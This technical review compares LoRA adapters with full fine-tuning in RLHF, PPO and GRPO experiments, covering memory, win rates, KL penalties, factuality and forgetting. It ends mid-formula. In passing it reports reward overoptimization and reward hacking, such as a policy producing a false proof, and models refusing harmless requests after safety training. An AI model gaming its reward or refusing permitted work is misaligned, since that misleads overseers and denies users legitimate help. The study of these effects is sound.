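In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA 7B using PPO with LoRA and compared it with a fully fine-tuned version of the same model that another group had released. This came closer to a direct test of LoRA against full fine-tuning in PPO than the Hydra experiments, which did not compare the two. When they removed the KL penalty, the win rate did not fall, which they attributed to LoRA itself keeping the policy near its starting point. If so, LoRA would partly replace the KL penalty as well as save memory.

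### From eight GPUs to two

The experiment used AlpacaFarm, an open-source platform for RLHF research that Dubois and colleagues released in 2023. It comes with a supervised model trained on 10,000 examples, a reward model trained on human judgments of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and a policy fully fine-tuned with PPO on a further 20,000 instructions. Sun and colleagues repeated only the PPO stage with LoRA, starting from the same supervised model and using the same reward model.

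The adapters had rank 8 and covered only the four attention matrices in each layer, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. The feed-forward matrices, which hold nearly two-thirds of LLaMA 7B's weights, had no adapters and stayed frozen.

Sun and colleagues report 16.7 million trained weights. A rank-8 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, so covering all 32 layers takes

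32 × 4 × 65,536 = 8,388,608 weights.

Twice that is 16,777,216, so the reported figure matches one adapter for the policy and one for the critic. Training the critic's output layer in full adds another 4,096 weights. The two adapters together equal about 0.25% of the model's weights, and the policy's adapter alone equals about 0.125%. At 16 bytes per trained weight, the pair takes 0.27 GB, compared with 10 GB for Hydra's rank-128 adapters.

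Full fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm needed eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. The LoRA version ran on two and finished 100 PPO steps in about 10 hours. One GPU held the policy and the critic, and the other held the reference model and the reward model. This layout left the second GPU idle much of the time. It also stored a separate reference model, when the policy with its adapter switched off could have served instead, so two GPUs is probably more than the method needs.

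### Win rates and the scaling factor

Each model answered 805 instructions. A pool of three OpenAI models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003 itself. Dubois and colleagues had found that the pool ranked systems much as human raters did, with a correlation of 0.98.

| Training | Penalty during PPO | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 37.0 |
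| PPO, full fine-tuning (released model) | Clamped KL | 46.7 |
| PPO, LoRA | Clamped KL | 47.5 |
| PPO, LoRA | Standard KL | 46.7 |
| PPO, LoRA | Squared error | 47.1 |
| PPO, LoRA | None | 48.2 |
| PPO, LoRA | Bregman | 49.0 |
| PPO, LoRA | Jensen–Shannon | 49.8 |

With the same penalty, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.8 points, or about six of the 805 instructions. The LoRA figures are averages over three training runs, with standard errors of at most 0.3 points. Those errors are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of instructions, which is about 1.8 points for a single model with a win rate near 50%. Win rates also depend on the judges: when AlpacaFarm's maintainers updated their pool of judges in June 2023, the released model's published win rate rose from 46.6% to 49.25%, though the model had not changed.

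The released model also had less training, equivalent to 40 of the LoRA run's 100 steps. Dubois and colleagues had chosen that checkpoint by its simulated win rate, so more steps might not have improved it, but nobody compared the two methods after equal amounts of training. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey cites the experiment as evidence that LoRA can match or slightly outperform full fine-tuning. The results support a rough match on this benchmark, but they are too close to show that LoRA is better.

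The result depended heavily on α, the constant that scales the adapter's effect. Sun and colleagues set α to 64, which multiplies B A by 64/8 = 8. With α at the LoRA code's default of 1, the multiplier was 1/8 and the win rate was about six points lower. PPO had raised the supervised model's win rate by about ten points, so the smaller multiplier lost more than half of that gain.

A likely reason is that a small α acts like a small learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam adjust A and B by amounts that depend little on the size of the gradient, so a multiplier 64 times smaller makes each step change the model much less, and the policy learns less in the same number of steps. A researcher who left α at its default could easily have concluded that rank 8 was too low for RLHF.

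### Removing the KL penalty

The full KL divergence at each position is a sum over every token in the vocabulary. To save memory, RLHF software usually estimates it from only the token the policy sampled, as log π − log π_ref. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the policy gives that token a lower probability than the reference model does. AlpacaFarm replaces negative values with zero (the "clamped" penalty in the table), which reduces the noise but introduces a bias.

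The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two. That average is always at least half the larger probability, so in the version Sun and colleagues used, the penalty for one token cannot exceed ½ log 2, or about 0.35. If the policy makes a token ten times more likely than the reference model does, the standard KL estimate is 2.3 and the Jensen–Shannon estimate is 0.30. If it makes the token a thousand times more likely, the estimates are 6.9 and 0.35. Jensen–Shannon therefore penalizes large changes very lightly, and its high win rate fits the finding that this setup worked without any penalty. It stayed ahead of the other options at every checkpoint after step 60, but its lead of 1.6 points over no penalty is small for 805 instructions.

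Sun and colleagues conjectured that the penalty was unnecessary because LoRA freezes most of the model, including the feed-forward layers and the token embeddings, and so discourages large departures from the reference model. Testing this would require a fully fine-tuned run without the penalty. They lacked the eight GPUs needed for that run and call its absence a major caveat. Without it, other explanations remain possible. PPO's clipping may have been enough on this data, or 100 steps may have been too few for serious damage. Gao and colleagues had found that stopping early can have much the same effect as a KL penalty.

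### How far the policy moved

Sun and colleagues' own measurements count against a strong form of the conjecture. They computed the full KL divergence on 28,000 tokens from the evaluation set, and it rose throughout training under every penalty. By step 180, it was six times as high without a penalty as in the standard KL run. A rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices could therefore move the policy, and the explicit penalty was restraining it.

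Win rates were highest when the KL divergence was between about 0.05 and 0.12 per token, and they dropped significantly beyond that. The reward rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence until that root reached about 0.4, which corresponds to a divergence of 0.16 per token. (To get beyond that point, the researchers had to train a policy that earned extra reward for diverging.) Between roughly 0.12 and 0.16, the reward model's scores were therefore still rising while the judges preferred the policy's responses less often. LoRA training thus showed the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues described.

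One of the paper's examples suggests what the reward model may have encouraged. Asked to check the statement that the product of two odd integers is odd, the supervised model answered "True." After PPO without a penalty, the LoRA policy reached the same correct conclusion but gave a longer answer with a false proof, in which the product jk equals (j − k) + (k − j), an expression that is always zero. The fully fine-tuned policy also gave a nonsensical explanation, so the fault was not particular to LoRA or to the missing penalty.

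Later work has also combined LoRA with a learned reward and no KL penalty. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Their reward model was trained on human ratings of politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. Training was stable, and the smallest model's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70. However, the scores came from the same reward model used in training, and the researchers checked for drift only by looking at the outputs, so the experiment could not have detected a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model.

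There is therefore little evidence that adapters prevent reward hacking, and the clear case of reward hacking in the Hydra study, on StackExchange, involved a LoRA policy.

### Collapse during training

A KL penalty can also prevent a different failure, in which training collapses and the reward itself falls. LoRA may help more with this. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B with PPO and full fine-tuning. When the KL coefficient was below 0.05, the policy suddenly began to refuse prompts or write incomplete sentences, and the reward dropped. They saw this across more than 20 runs. They remark in passing that LoRA may reach a higher reward because it can keep improving where a fully fine-tuned policy would already have collapsed.

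In the workshop paper *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that Sun and colleagues could not, though on a different kind of task. They used GRPO to train Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A program computed the reward from the correctness and format of the answer, so this was RLVR. They varied the LoRA rank from 4 to 128 and trained each version with and without a KL penalty.

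Divergence from the reference model grew with rank in all three model families. It was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Removing the penalty hardly changed accuracy. On GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark used for training, the average change was between −0.04 and +1.49 points. Training remained stable even at rank 128 in these short runs, although *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that GRPO training can collapse at high ranks.

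Removing the penalty also eliminated the pass through the reference model. Rottman and colleagues report that this cut training time by 7% to 20%, but these figures seem to be differences in minutes rather than percentages. Based on the run times in their tables, the reduction was about 5% to 11%.

For the direct comparison, they trained Gemma-3-1B with rank-16 adapters and with full fine-tuning:

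| Method | Final reward with KL penalty | Final reward without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | Just below 4.0 | Just below 4.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.0 | 0 |

The LoRA runs also stayed about ten times closer to the reference model than the fully fine-tuned runs did, with or without the penalty. Adding the penalty made a much smaller difference.

This result is the clearest support for the idea that LoRA restrains the policy, but the learning rate may explain much of it. Rottman and colleagues appear to have used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for both methods, while Lin and colleagues settled on 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ for LoRA in their PPO experiments. By that standard, the rate in the Gemma comparison was five times too high for full fine-tuning and half the usual rate for LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model could have collapsed because its steps were too large. Its reward was lower even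 with the penalty, which suggests that the settings did not suit it.

A low-rank constraint is not always necessary for stable training without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model with GRPO and no KL penalty. They found that the weight changes had full rank, yet the model learned its new tasks and kept its earlier abilities. Rottman and colleagues describe their own results as preliminary because they come from 300-step runs with one random seed.

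They also offer a mathematical argument for why rank should matter. For a model with a single layer, they show that the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about μ e^μ, where

μ = √(rk) · ( ‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖ ).

Here r is the rank, k is the number of inputs, A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting matrices, and ΔA and ΔB are the changes training makes to them. The double bars denote the most a matrix can stretch a vector. A higher rank raises this upper bound, which allows the policy to move further.

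The upper bound explains little of the measured divergence. When the researchers substitute typical sizes for the matrices, the bound depends on rank through the term (2√r + √d + √k)², where d is the number of outputs. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, this term rises by only 43% between rank 4 and rank 128, while the measured divergence rose by a factor of ten or more. The exponential can enlarge the difference, but the derivation holds only for small changes. It also assumes that A and B both start with random values, whereas LoRA normally starts with B at zero. Rottman and colleagues present the bound as intuition, not as a prediction for full-sized models.

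### Factual accuracy and length

Sun and colleagues also tested whether PPO made the models less truthful. Each model wrote biographies of 183 people. FActScore, an automatic measure, split the biographies into individual facts and measured the share supported by Wikipedia. The last two columns below multiply that share by the average number of facts in a biography, so they are approximate.

| Model | FActScore (%) | Tokens | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
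|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 39.7 | 121 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | 34.5 | 248 | 12.8 | 24.3 |
| PPO, LoRA, clamped KL | 39.4 | 171 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| PPO, LoRA, Jensen–Shannon | 38.2 | 199 | 11.7 | 19.0 |
| PPO, LoRA, no penalty | 38.4 | 218 | 13.0 | 20.9 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the score by 5.2 points, and LoRA with the same kind of penalty lowered it by 0.3. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA's regularizing effect protected the model's accuracy. But the fully fine-tuned model's biographies were 45% longer, and longer texts tend to be less accurate.

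Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, showed this by having GPT-4o write biographies of the same 183 people, changing only the requested length. The share of correct facts was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and about 90.5% at 500. Early mistakes did not seem to cause later ones. When the researchers planted an error in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. They concluded that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less reliable ones. LLaMA 7B is a far weaker model, so it may run out of reliable facts sooner.

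However, length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The LoRA policy without a penalty scored 3.9 points higher than the fully fine-tuned policy, even though its biographies were nearly as long. The fully fine-tuned policy's biographies were 30 tokens longer and contained about three more unsupported facts, but no more supported ones.

FActScore checks a biography against a single Wikipedia page, so a true fact from elsewhere counts as unsupported. This could put longer biographies at a further disadvantage if they include more details that the page leaves out. Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore agreed with human checkers on only 70% of facts. A fairer test would use biographies of the same length from every model and include more than one fully fine-tuned model.

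### Whether adapters reduce forgetting

Biographies test one ability, but RLHF can also damage others, an effect called the "alignment tax" in the InstructGPT experiments. LoRA should reduce this damage if it limits how much a model changes. Lin and colleagues found that as training raised the reward of their 3-billion-weight model, its reading comprehension and translation got worse. LoRA reduced these losses but also lowered the reward. Adapters on the feed-forward layers alone needed a rank of 512 to reach a reasonable reward, while adapters on both the attention and feed-forward layers did well at rank 16.

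In this comparison, Lin and colleagues first trained a model by rejection sampling, which generates many responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes on it. They then used the selected responses to fine-tune the original model with LoRA, so the LoRA model was not trained on its own responses. The result may differ for an adapter trained directly with PPO.

Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better balance between reward and forgetting than nearly all the other methods tested. If all the trained weights are in a LoRA adapter, this averaging only requires multiplying B A by a number between 0 and 1. A developer could therefore choose the balance after training, without repeating it.

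A similar trade-off appears when models are trained to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used DPO on 4,000 safety examples. For full fine-tuning, they also tried adding 12,000 general preference pairs. Each cell below gives the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, followed by the score on the knowledge test MMLU.

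| DPO training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05 / 70.43 | 18.30 / 54.48 | 56.70 / 56.81 |
| Full, safety data only | 15.95 / 69.98 | 6.45 / 11.83 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Full, with general data | 29.95 / 70.50 | 21.15 / 54.98 | 37.20 / 53.04 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 29.40 / 70.20 | 11.15 / 54.40 | 40.00 / 55.12 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone blocked more attacks than LoRA, but the MMLU scores of two models fell far below the 25% that guessing would give. The models had probably not lost that much knowledge, since Mou and colleagues found that they often refused harmless requests. LoRA avoided this but learned less of the intended behavior, as did full fine-tuning with general data mixed in. On two other jailbreak tests, that mixture did better than LoRA for Qwen and Mistral but worse for Llama. LoRA had a clearer advantage when the researchers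 trained the models to imitate safe refusals. On Qwen, it cut successful attacks to 7.80% and lowered the MATH-500 mathematics score only from 71.2 to 70.2. Full fine-tuning on the same data nearly eliminated successful attacks but lowered the mathematics score to 60.4.

Freezing most of the weights does not reliably prevent forgetting. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports losses on some tasks after DPO with a rank-8 adapter in only 8 of a model's 32 layers, which trained 0.034% of its weights. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and the trained network's outputs on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. For language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, a correlation of 0.52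 across models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation. Using a small adapter or measuring a small KL divergence therefore cannot replace testing the model's abilities directly.

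## PE-RLHF: Google's direct comparison with full fine-tuning

Researchers at Google trained reward models and policies with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same data. The Hydra team had found this comparison too expensive, and Sun and colleagues could make it only against another group's model. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues reported the first results in *PERL* in March 2024. That September they published a revised version, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which calls the method PE-RLHF.

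Both versions conclude that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning. The reward-model results mostly support this, but the policy results are much less consistent, with LoRA far behind in one comparison and far ahead in another. Neither version reports repeated runs that might explain why.

### How the comparison worked

The March version trained policies on only two datasets, both for summarization. The September version used six datasets, covering summarization, harmless and helpful answers, operating a phone, and questions about images. It used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 language model (XXS, XS and S) and Gemini Pro, which can also process images.

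The researchers attached adapters only to the attention matrices, which may itself limit LoRA's performance. At rank 16, the adapters had about 0.09% as many weights as PaLM 2 S, compared with nearly 5% for each of Hydra's adapters.

Sidahmed and colleagues trained the policies with a version of REINFORCE that includes a KL penalty. In the March experiment on Reddit posts, each batch contained 128 sampled summaries. The same fixed reward model scored them for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so differences between the policies come from how they were trained and not from what rewarded them. But the reward models in the March policy experiments were fully fine-tuned, so those experiments did not test adapters in reward modeling and policy training at once.

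In the September version, a larger model, PaLM 2 L, judged the policies' answers. The researchers compared its judgments with human labels on 50 samples. The two matched on 77.2% of summaries and 90.7% of answers rated for harmlessness, and the paper reports no agreement rate for the other tasks. With 50 samples, the summarization figure has a standard error of about six percentage points.

A judge that is often wrong can also hide a real gap between models. If its mistakes are random, each one gives a win to the wrong model, and at 77.2% agreement these mistakes shrink a difference in win rate by nearly half. Two models ten points apart would appear about five points apart.

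### Reward-model accuracy

The March version gives separate results for each LoRA rank. For each task, the table shows the best result among ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16, and the average of the four, calculated from the paper's figures. Memory and speed are relative to full fine-tuning.

| Task | PaLM 2 size | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA, best rank (%) | LoRA, average of ranks (%) | Peak memory | Speed |
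|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | S | 78.7 | 79.7 (rank 4) | 77.8 | 50% | 1.7× |
| Harmless answers | S | 76.6 | 79.1 (rank 8) | 77.2 | 43% | 1.6× |
| Helpful answers | XS | 82.0 | 82.6 (rank 1) | 81.9 | 50% | 1.6× |
| Operating a phone | S | 93.1 | 92.2 (rank 16) | 91.7 | 56% | 1.9× |
| Neutral answers on sensitive topics | S | 85.2 | 88.5 (rank 1) | 86.9 | 50% | 1.4× |
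| Taking coffee orders | XS | 96.2 | 96.8 (rank 8) | 95.6 | 67% | 1.5× |

The accuracies cannot be compared across tasks. For the phone task, the researchers replaced half of the correct actions in human demonstrations with random wrong ones, which a reward model can spot fairly easily. In the coffee data, 86% of the labels were thumbs-up, so a model that always predicted a thumbs-up would score about 86% on data with the same mix.

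With the best rank, LoRA beats full fine-tuning on five of the six tasks and scores 1.2 points higher on average across all six. Averaged over the four ranks, it scores 0.1 points lower. Much of the apparent lead therefore comes from choosing the rank after seeing the results. Even if rank made no difference, the best of four runs would on average score about one standard deviation above their mean. Full fine-tuning has no rank to choose, so it had fewer attempts. On the phone task, the researchers tried 16 combinations of learning rate and dropout (randomly disabling parts of the model during training) for full fine-tuning and 16 for each LoRA rank.

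The pattern across ranks also looks more like noise than a real effect. On harmlessness, accuracy rose from 76.0% at rank 1 to 79.1% at rank 8, then fell to 75.0% at rank 16. All the accuracies for this task match multiples of 1/512 after rounding, which suggests a test set of 512 pairs. If so, LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning at rank 8 is 13 pairs, and the drop from rank 8 to rank 16 is 21 pairs.

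The search for learning rates may also have held back full fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, harmlessness, helpfulness and neutrality, the best rate for full fine-tuning was the lowest one tried, so an even lower rate might have worked better. On the phone task, the search for full fine-tuning included lower rates, and the best rate for PaLM 2 S was in the middle of the range. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every rank on that task.

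These results don't suggest that LoRA has a large disadvantage. On these tasks, reward models trained using adapters with less than 0.1% as many weights as the model scored within a point or two of fully fine-tuned ones, in either direction. The data are insufficient to tell which method is slightly better.

### Why the reward model saves more memory than the policy

In the September version, training a reward model with LoRA needed 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning, depending on the dataset. The reinforcement learning loop needed roughly 73% to 80%.

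LoRA saves memory only on the model being trained. Reward-model training involves no other model, but the reinforcement learning loop also keeps a reference model and a reward model in memory, both frozen whether or not LoRA is used. According to Sidahmed and colleagues, the loop needs at least twice as much memory as ordinary fine-tuning.

A short calculation shows that this accounts for the measurements. Let M be the memory needed for full fine-tuning of a reward model. On most tasks LoRA halved it, a saving of 0.5M. If the policy is the same size, LoRA saves about the same amount there, but the loop needs 2M in total:

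0.5M / 2M = 25%

In the March experiment on Reddit posts, the saving was 23% to 24%. The saving would have been smaller if the loop had needed more than 2M.

LoRA should cut the memory for a reward model by much more than half according to the earlier byte counts, but those counts leave out activations. Longer examples produce more activations, which is one reason the savings vary between datasets. Google's memory figures are also compiler estimates, and they depend on its choice of optimizer. Hydra's approach could save more by sharing one base model between the reward model and the policy, but a fully fine-tuned reward model can't do this because it has its own weights.

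The speedups differ for a similar reason. Reward models trained 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast with LoRA, and policies on Reddit posts trained 1.13 times as fast. As the Hydra section explains, LoRA cuts the arithmetic of an update by about a third. That alone would make updates up to 1.5 times as fast, so the larger gains must have other sources, such as fewer optimizer calculations and less data to exchange between processors.

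In the reinforcement learning loop, LoRA speeds up only the policy update. If the update became 1.7 times as fast, as reward-model training did on the same data, then an overall speedup of 1.13 times implies that updates took about 28% of the time in each step under full fine-tuning. In that case, even an instantaneous update would have made the loop only 1.4 times as fast.

### Policy results

The policy results use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row. The first three rows come from the March version and the last three from the September version.

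| Task and model | Measure | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 S | Highest reward reached | 2.27 | 2.18 (rank 16) |
| Text-message summaries, PaLM 2 XXS | Predicted summary quality | 0.372 | 0.411 (rank 8) |
| Text-message summaries, PaLM 2 XXS | Support from the original messages | 0.876 | 0.921 (rank 8) |
| Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 XXS | Judged quality | 48.4 | 31.7 |
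| Operating a phone, PaLM 2 XS | Task score | 52.4 | 69.4 |
| Visual question answering, Gemini Pro | Improvement in points | 5.5 | 3.9 |

On PaLM 2 S, LoRA came close to full fine-tuning's reward. The scores have an arbitrary zero point, so only the difference between them matters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 0.09 corresponds to a 52% chance that a person prefers the fully fine-tuned policy's summary, assuming that the reward model is accurate and each summary gets its policy's average score.

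That assumption is weak because both policies were trained to raise this reward. The text-message experiment used two automatic graders separate from the reward. One predicted whether a person would approve of the summary on six criteria, such as grammar and conciseness, and the other checked whether the original messages supported the summary. LoRA beat full fine-tuning on both measures at every rank from 8 to 64. Overoptimization could explain this if full fine-tuning raised the reward further at the expense of quality, but this can't be checked from the experiment's results table, which omits the reward.

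On Reddit summaries with the smallest model, LoRA scored 31.7 and full fine-tuning scored 48.4, the study's clearest case of LoRA falling short of full fine-tuning. The gap is about as large in the other direction on the phone task with PaLM 2 XS, where LoRA scored 69.4 and full fine-tuning scored 52.4. It is hard to see why training fewer weights should lower the score by 17 points on one task and raise it by 17 on another. A badly chosen learning rate or a failed run could produce a gap that size. On the phone task with PaLM 2 XXS, both methods left the policy worse than the supervised model it started from, so at least some of these runs were not working well.

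The result is less striking on VQAv2, a benchmark of short questions about images. LoRA at rank 32 gained 3.9 points and full fine-tuning gained 5.5, so LoRA achieved about 71% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The headline figures for the other tasks use lower ranks.

### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

Sidahmed and colleagues report that LoRA generally gets closer to full fine-tuning as models grow. The March results, shown below, can be used to check this claim. Each cell gives LoRA's score minus full fine-tuning's, in percentage points for the reward models and in units of reward for the policy.

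| Task | XXS | XS | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: Reddit summaries (rank 4) | −2.2 | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Reward model: harmless answers (rank 8) | −0.9 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| Reward model: helpful answers (best rank) | −1.5 | +0.6 | – |
| Reward model: operating a phone (best rank) | +3.1 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| Reward model: neutral answers (best rank) | +1.7 | +0.7 | +3.3 |
| Reward model: coffee orders (best rank) | 0.0 | +0.6 | – |
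| Policy: Reddit summaries (rank 16) | −0.28 | −0.14 | −0.09 |

The results for Reddit summaries and harmlessness fit the claim well. On the phone task, the trend was the opposite, and LoRA was ahead on the smaller models but behind on the largest. On neutral answers, LoRA had its biggest lead with PaLM 2 S, but this was partly because full fine-tuning did worse with S than with the smaller XS.

The policy results on Reddit posts are the best evidence for an effect of model size. By the same Bradley–Terry conversion, the reward gap of 0.28 on XXS would give full fine-tuning a 57% chance of having the preferred summary, compared with 52% on S. LoRA is also behind in the September result for XXS, which uses a different measure. But LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on text-message summaries with XXS, so a small model does not always put LoRA at a disadvantage. LoRA trails on VQAv2 with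 Gemini Pro, which is another reason not to assume that scale alone closes the gap.

### The choice of rank

The September version's main results table uses rank 1 for harmlessness, rank 32 for VQAv2 and rank 16 for the other policies. A developer who picks one rank in advance can't expect to match all of those results. The text also contradicts a table caption on whether rank matters.

Similarly, the March version describes a steady increase in reward with rank on Reddit posts, but the reward fell from 2.09 at rank 1 to 2.05 at rank 4, then rose to 2.14 at rank 8 and 2.18 at rank 16. The overall upward trend may be due to chance, since the paper reports only one result for each rank. On text-message summaries, the lowest rank tested did best.

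Sidahmed, Hutcheson and colleagues (2024) claim in a draft abstract on Google's research site that a single set of parameters matched full RLHF on every task. That would largely remove the problem of choosing a rank afterward. But the draft has the letter X in place of the number of tasks, and the September table mixes ranks, so it does not demonstrate the claim.

### A follow-up with 300 examples

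An overlapping team at Google returned to one of the March tasks, which was to answer questions on sensitive topics from a neutral point of view. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) trained models on 300 examples produced by four expert writers. Each example had a question, an answer and a neutrality score averaged over several annotators. They compared reinforcement learning with adapters against full RLHF, ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning, and picking the best of ten responses.

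The test consisted of 1,190 new questions, ten on each of 119 topics, 30 of which were absent from the training data. Reinforcement learning with adapters produced neutral answers 99.08% of the time, compared with 97.06% for the strongest alternative. The differences were larger on finer points of quality. The share of answers with supporting details rose from 60.25% to 85.21%, and the share that avoided oversimplifying from 68.74% to 91.43%.

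These figures measure the advantage over the best competing method, not necessarily over full RLHF. The more relevant finding is that methods that updated all the weights, including RLHF, overfitted the small dataset, while the adapters did not perceptibly overfit. Hoffmann and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar topics.

Adapters also did well in supervised learning with very little data. In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 12 language-understanding tasks, using 20 random seeds for the smaller tasks and 10 for the larger ones.

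| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 62.7 | 70.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| More than 10,000 | 91.3 | 90.6 |

LoRA was ahead by eight points on the smallest datasets and slightly behind on the others. Its advantage on small datasets may help explain its lead in Google's neutrality experiments, which had only 300 examples. Most preference datasets are far larger. For example, the Reddit data in *PERL* contains 92,000 comparisons and the harmlessness data 42,000.

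### Choosing a checkpoint

Sidahmed and colleagues trained the Reddit and harmlessness reward models for 5,000 steps and picked the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. *Don't stop me now* (2026) calls this post-hoc checkpoint selection, as distinct from early stopping, which ends training once the validation score stops improving.

Either approach is fair if the final score comes from separate data. If the same data are used for both selection and the final score, random fluctuations inflate the score, especially for methods whose results fluctuate more. Chen and colleagues measured this effect on RTE, a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They split the evaluation data in half and always tested on the second half. In one version they chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the first half, and in the other by its accuracy on the second.

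| Data used to choose the checkpoint | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the test data | 79.3 | 75.1 | 4.2 |
| The test data themselves | 79.6 | 77.7 | 1.9 |

Choosing on the test data removed more than half of the gap without making LoRA any better. The effect was even larger for prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer of the model. Its score rose from 57.8 to 67.2. (Hu and colleagues' original LoRA experiments kept the two kinds of data separate, according to Chen and colleagues.)

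Google's March policy experiments report the highest reward reached in each run, so the same score is used to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it. This could favor LoRA or full fine-tuning, depending on which method's reward fluctuates more. The checkpoint with the highest reward may also not be the best one, because of overoptimization. It would be better to choose the checkpoint using one set of prompts and report human or independent judgments on another.

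### Tuning the learning rate

A more recent experiment shows that an apparently solid gap can disappear with better tuning. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, and their models were much smaller than those used in RLHF. But they controlled the comparison more carefully than the PE-RLHF study did.

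The first comparison used conventional learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. Over 15 runs of each method, an encoder (a model that reads the whole prompt at once and outputs a label) averaged 82.6% accuracy with LoRA and 84.6% with full fine-tuning. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst fully fine-tuned run, so the difference was not caused by a few bad runs.

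The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. The best rate for both was a quarter of the original, but LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate. At five times the original rate, LoRA's validation accuracy fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%.

| Learning rates | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Full minus LoRA, with 90% interval |
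|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 82.57 | 84.63 | +2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Chosen by the same search | 84.45 | 84.07 | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) |

The two-point gap disappeared, and LoRA's results varied much less between runs. An earlier search had used the test data to choose LoRA's learning rate and seemed to gain 1.04 to 1.34 points. The team calculated that this selection alone could have produced a gain of 1.03 points, and switched to validation data.

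The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction. Alderete and colleagues cite Melis and colleagues (2018), who found that a reported improvement can reverse once the baseline receives the same tuning as its competitor. Dodge and colleagues (2019) found that which of two models performed better could depend on how many settings researchers tried for each.

Google's study may have errors of both kinds. For the reward models, the learning rate was tuned separately for each method, and the best rate for LoRA was ten times that for full fine-tuning on Reddit posts and 20 times on harmlessness. LoRA also benefited from a choice of ranks, while the best rate for full fine-tuning was often at the end of the range searched. For the Reddit policies, however, Sidahmed and colleagues give a single learning rate, 10⁻⁵, picked from five candidates. If they used it for both methods, it may have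 been too low for LoRA, which could explain part of the gap in reward. For one task in the September version, they mention trying only two rates for the policy.

### Repeated runs and a margin for equality

A run's result also depends on its random seed, which determines the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness because the policy samples its own training responses. The PE-RLHF papers do not show repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of any gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from chance.

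Alderete and colleagues report that Dodge and colleagues (2020) found standard deviations of 6 to 10 points between seeds when fine-tuning BERT-Large on small datasets. They also cite simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), in which comparing one run of each method found a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real improvements.

Alderete and colleagues use a standard formula for the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting:

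2.8 · s · √(2/n)

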